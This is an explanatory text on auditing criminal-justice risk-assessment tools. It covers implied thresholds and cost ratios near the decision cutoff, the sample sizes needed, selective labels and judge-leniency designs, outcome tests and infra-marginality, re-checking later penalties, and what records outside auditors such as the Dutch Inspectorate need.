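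An auditor should compare scores with outcomes in a band around each group's threshold. Errors far from the threshold matter less. For example, if people scored at 5 percent reoffend 8 percent of the time, the court releases them either way.

A correction that makes the average score right can leave a group's scores wrong. OxRec's formulas are based on data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. When the Dutch test showed that the formulas overestimated risk, the developer lowered everyone's score in the same way. But the Dutch services run the tool as if nobody had a severe mental illness, so people with one get scores that are too low. The services also define 11 of the 13 inputs differently from the developer. For example, they count voluntary work and caring for children as having a job, while the original model counted only paid work.

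### What cost ratio do the decisions imply?

An auditor can use the threshold formula in reverse to find the cost ratio that the court's decisions imply. If a share t of the people exactly at the threshold reoffend, that ratio is t / (1 − t). A reoffending rate of 0.40 at the threshold implies a ratio of 0.40 / 0.60, or 2 to 3, which is the ratio the invented court published for group B. If the auditor finds that only 33 percent of B's members at the threshold reoffend, the court is in practice using group A's ratio of 1 to 2 and not giving B the protection it promised.

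In *Fairness On The Ground*, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) describe how a team at Facebook adapted this idea for large working systems, such as software that removes bullying posts. They distinguish the decision threshold, which is the score at which the software acts, from the implied threshold, which is how often people or posts with that score turn out to be positive cases. They call their estimate of the implied threshold "prevalence at the threshold". The paper explains the method with hypothetical cases and gives no measurements from Facebook's systems. Its cost ratio is the inverse of the one used here, so an implied threshold of 0.40 corresponds to a ratio of 1.5 in the paper.

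Bakalar and colleagues write that designers in criminal justice might give more weight to false positives for groups that later face harsher penalties for having been incarcerated. They regard this as a choice for policymakers. An auditor could then use their measure to check whether the system carries out that choice.

Few people score exactly at the threshold, so the auditor has to use people near it, and a plain average of their outcomes can mislead. Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and the band around it contains 150 people with a 35 percent risk and 50 with a 45 percent risk. The average is 37.5 percent because lower scores are more common. Bakalar and colleagues instead fit a straight line to the outcomes in the band and use its value at the threshold, which here is 40 percent. The fit gives more weight to people closer to the threshold, with someone halfway to the edge of the band counting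 about two-thirds as much as someone at the center.

When judges decide without a score, an auditor has no visible threshold to examine. Bakalar and colleagues estimate one using signal detection theory from psychology. The theory assumes that decision-makers form an impression of each case, that the impressions of the two kinds of cases follow two bell curves of equal width, and that decision-makers act when the impression is strong enough. An auditor can then calculate the cutoff from the two error rates and use the base rate to convert it into a probability. Under the 0.40 threshold, Group B had a false positive rate of 21 percent, a false negative rate of 49 percent and a base rate of 30 percent. These figures imply a threshold of 0.37, and any threshold between 0.36 and 0.42 would have produced the same decisions. The method works less well if cases fall into three kinds, such as plainly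 safe, plainly dangerous and unclear.

An implied ratio describes the decisions, not anyone's intentions. If it differs from the published ratio, the cause may be a faulty input or too little data. Bakalar and colleagues advise finding the cause instead of adjusting the program until the numbers match.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the auditor knows the outcomes of 200 members of B close to the threshold, and 72 of them, or 36 percent, reoffended. The standard error is the square root of 0.36 × 0.64 / 200, which is 0.034. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 29 to 43 percent. It includes both 0.33 and 0.40, so the auditor cannot tell whether the court applied A's threshold or B's. The implied cost ratio could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.75.

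The auditor would need about 1,000 people to get an interval around 36 percent that excluded both thresholds. Comparing two groups directly also takes a large sample. If people at the threshold reoffend 33 percent of the time in group A and 40 percent in group B, the auditor needs about 740 people near the threshold in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 200 in each, the margin of error on that 7-point gap is 9 points.

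A county could pool several years of cases, but policing and the tool may have changed over that time. Counties that use the same tool and thresholds could also pool their cases. If there are still too few cases, the auditor should report the interval and say that the test could not distinguish the two thresholds, because "no significant difference" would sound like evidence that the court had used the same threshold for everyone.

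### What would the detained people have done?

These calculations need outcomes for people on both sides of the threshold, but courts detain many of those above it, and nobody can observe whether a detained person would have reoffended if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Released people are a poor substitute because judges choose whom to release. Suppose the score gives 150 members of group B a 42 percent chance of reoffending, and the judge releases the 50 who seem safest. If 15 of the 50 reoffend, the observed rate is 30 percent. If the score is right, 63 of the 150 would reoffend if all were released, including 48 of the 100 detained. Without trusting the score, the auditor knows only that the overall rate lies between 10 percent, if none of the detained would have reoffended, and 77 percent, if all of them would have.

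An auditor can fill much of this gap by comparing judges who see similar defendants. Arnold and colleagues did this with bail judges in New York City, where cases are assigned nearly at random, to estimate how all defendants of each race would have behaved if released. Suppose three judges with similar defendants release 70, 80 and 90 percent of them, and 24, 27 and 30 percent of the people they release reoffend. Extending this trend suggests that 33 percent would reoffend if a judge released everyone. The strictest judge released 70 of every 100 defendants, and about 17 of those reoffended. The other 16 of the 33 would-be reoffenders must be among the 30 people this judge detained, so the judge detained about 14 people who would not have reoffended.

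Arnold and colleagues used this method to estimate that about two-thirds of New York's racial gap in release rates remains among people with the same risk. By their most conservative estimate, 87 percent of the judges released white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct at different rates. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, by the same three economists, adapts the method to a tool's recommendations. The auditor then needs to know each race's average potential for misconduct and how closely the recommendations track it.

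The same comparison can show the risk of people at a judge's margin, meaning those whom a stricter judge detains and a more lenient one releases. In the invented example, going from 70 to 80 releases per 100 defendants adds ten people, about five of whom reoffend, so their risk is nearly 50 percent. This reading assumes that the lenient judge would release everybody whom the strict judge releases, which researchers dispute. The estimate of average risk does not need that assumption, but it needs some judges who release almost everyone, or a fitted line that can be trusted beyond the data. Either approach takes thousands of cases and many judges, which a rural county does not have.

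A randomized trial needs fewer assumptions. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, report the first results of one in Dane County, Wisconsin. The clerk's office gave the judge a defendant's Public Safety Assessment if the case number ended in an even digit, and withheld it otherwise. The judge released defendants on a signature bond, a promise to return that requires no money, in 705 of 948 cases with the assessment (74 percent) and 705 of 943 without it (75 percent). The assessment may have made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men deemed risky, but it had little effect on racial differences. Imai and colleagues also evaluated the tool's recommendations under different weights for each kind of error, and concluded that the recommendations may be needlessly severe unless a county gives enough weight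 to new crimes and missed court dates.

The trial helps with missing outcomes because both sets of defendants contain, on average, the same share of would-be reoffenders. Each would-be reoffender is either detained or released and seen to reoffend. The change in false positives under a new rule therefore equals the change in the number of detentions plus the change in the number of released people who reoffend. In the invented example, raising B's threshold reduced detentions by 200 and increased reoffending by 72, so false positives fell by 128. An auditor could get this figure from a trial without learning what any detained person would have done.

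Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, applied this reasoning to the Dane County data. Showing the judge the assessment did not change the overall rate of mistakes. Following the tool's recommendations in every case would have produced more mistakes than the judge made, mainly because the tool recommended cash bail for more people who would not have offended. Some defendants pay cash bail and avoid detention, so the trial does not exactly measure the errors discussed here. But a county that assigned a new threshold by case number could run the same analysis for each group, and the results would also reflect the judges' departures from the recommendations.

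### Why do average outcomes mislead?

A quicker audit would compare how often flagged people reoffend in each group. If flagged members of B reoffend more often than flagged members of A, B seems to have a higher threshold. Economists call this an outcome test and often use it to study police searches and lending. But the comparison can mislead because each group's average includes people far above the threshold, as three invented groups show.

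| | Threshold | Flagged at 36% risk | Flagged at 42% risk | Flagged at 60% risk | Flagged people who would reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.33 | 100 | 0 | 300 | 54% |
| Group 2 | 0.33 | 300 | 0 | 100 | 42% |
| Group 3 | 0.40 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 54% |

Groups 1 and 2 have the same threshold, but the outcome test suggests that group 2 faces a stricter one. The test shows no difference between groups 1 and 3, even though their thresholds differ. This problem is called infra-marginality because most of the people in the average are not at the margin. *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (2021) shows that it arises in cash bail decisions, where it can make an unbiased judge appear biased.

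Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, tried to solve this problem by estimating each group's distribution of risk and its threshold together. In data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, they found that the outcome test gives misleading results in practice. Their alternative relies on choosing the right mathematical form for the distribution of risk, because the data alone do not determine it.

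Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, offer a simpler test that combines two imperfect ones. One compares how often officials make a decision about each group, and the other compares how those decisions turn out. They prove that at least one of the two must be correct if a group's share of the people at each level of risk steadily rises or steadily falls as risk increases. Under that condition, if both tests agree, their conclusion is correct.

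This combined test suits courts because it can use released defendants, whose outcomes are known. Under the group-specific thresholds in the invented example, the court releases 65 percent of A and 70 percent of B, and 14 percent of A's released members reoffend, compared with 21 percent of B's. The court releases B's members more often, and those it releases reoffend more often, so both comparisons indicate that B has the higher threshold for detention. With a threshold of 0.33 for both groups, the court would release 65 percent of A and 50 percent of B, with reoffending rates of 14 and 15 percent. The comparisons would then disagree, so the auditor could draw no conclusion.

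Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law school, police stops and COMPAS scores. They applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people. The condition can fail if officials can tell safe people from risky ones more easily in one group. Arnold and colleagues estimate that judges in New York had less precise information about Black defendants' risk, so an auditor there should check the condition before relying on the result. The proof also doesn't cover comparisons adjusted for the charge or the criminal record. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), an audit of academic peer review, describes its method only as "inspired by" the robust test, partly because it adjusted for reviewers' scores.

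Even when the test works, it can confirm only that B's threshold is higher than A's, not that B's threshold is 0.40. It can therefore supplement the estimate at the threshold but not replace it.

### Have the later penalties changed?

An ordinary audit of a risk tool covers its predictions and decisions. If a policy weights false positives by later penalties, the audit also needs to check those penalties, because the policy's justification can disappear while the software still works correctly. In the worked example, a needless detention carries a 25 percent chance of a later penalty, which does 2 units of harm in group A and 4 in group B. If the penalty's harm in B fell to 3 units, the total harm of a false positive there would drop from 2 to 1.75 and the threshold from 0.40 to 0.37. If the penalty's harm in B fell to 2 units, the groups would be alike and both thresholds should be 0.33.

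The auditor should re-estimate the penalties with the method that produced the original weights, preferably by comparing similar defendants assigned to strict and lenient judges. Average sentences would be a bad guide. Once B's threshold rises, the court detains only the group's riskier members, who probably have longer records, so the average sentence of those detained could rise even if judges had become no harsher toward B.

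The facts that justify a group-specific weight or threshold can change quickly. If North Carolina had given Black probationers a higher threshold, its 2011 reform would have removed most of the reason for it, and a weight set for ten years could have stayed in use for years after that.

Small changes are hard to detect, so the public body should decide in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the first study estimates the extra harm in B at 0.5 units (95 percent interval 0.1 to 0.9), and a later study estimates it at 0.2 (−0.2 to 0.6). A body that follows the best estimate would lower B's threshold from 0.40 to 0.36, while one that requires clear evidence would return it to 0.33. Either rule is defensible, but if officials chose between them after seeing the results, they could pick whichever gave the answer they preferred.

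The safest arrangement is for each weight to expire on a fixed date unless a new study supports it, because agencies tend to leave a working tool alone. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec might lead to ethnic profiling, partly through inputs such as income and neighborhood. According to the Inspectorate, the probation services judged that there was no discrimination and took no steps to measure or reduce it. If a weight had an expiry date, the same inaction would end it. A review could also find that the penalties had grown further apart, in which case the formula would raise B's threshold.

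### Who can audit, and what do they need?

The people who built the tool or chose its weights should not be the only ones checking it. The Dutch Inspectorate is a good model of an outside auditor with enough access. Between January and October 2025, it interviewed staff and examined policy documents, the original design, the program code and the history of changes to that code. It warned the probation services' directors in July, before finishing. It recommended checking the software after every change, testing the tool regularly on the people it is used for, and reporting on progress every six months. The services began repairs and later paused the tool, OxRec, until they had finished them.

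National audit offices can do this work too. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examined iTrechter, an algorithm used by the police, in its 2026 report on the justice ministry, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*. The AI Act will add legal duties, though the Inspectorate expects them to apply to OxRec only from 2030. Data-protection law already required an impact assessment, but the services had not done one.

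In the United States, the National Institute of Justice hires outside researchers for PATTERN's annual reviews. They found the early scoring errors because they had the original data and program files. They follow released prisoners at every risk level, so missing outcomes are a much smaller problem than in bail. But for the 2024 review, the researchers calculated the scores themselves from old prison records, so their work tests the tool but cannot show whether staff gave each prisoner the right level.

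Journalists and defense lawyers usually have less information. ProPublica's records from Broward County were enough to compare error rates but not to test the formula inside COMPAS. The table lists the records each part of an audit requires.

| What the auditor checks | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Whether officials applied the thresholds | Original case files, program code, its history of changes, and the threshold in force on each date |
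| Accuracy near the threshold | Scores, recorded group and later arrests for each person |
| The implied cost ratio | The same records, plus each decision and the judge who made it |
| Later penalties | Pleas, convictions, sentences and revocations for each person, plus the bail judge |
| The weights themselves | The published harms, the studies behind them, and any adjustment for jail space |

The auditor needs each defendant's race to check whether the score is accurate for each group, even where the law forbids using race in a threshold. An agency may be more reluctant to release the judges' names, since the results could show which judges detain the largest number of harmless people. Replacing each name with a code would still let the auditor compare strict judges with lenient ones.
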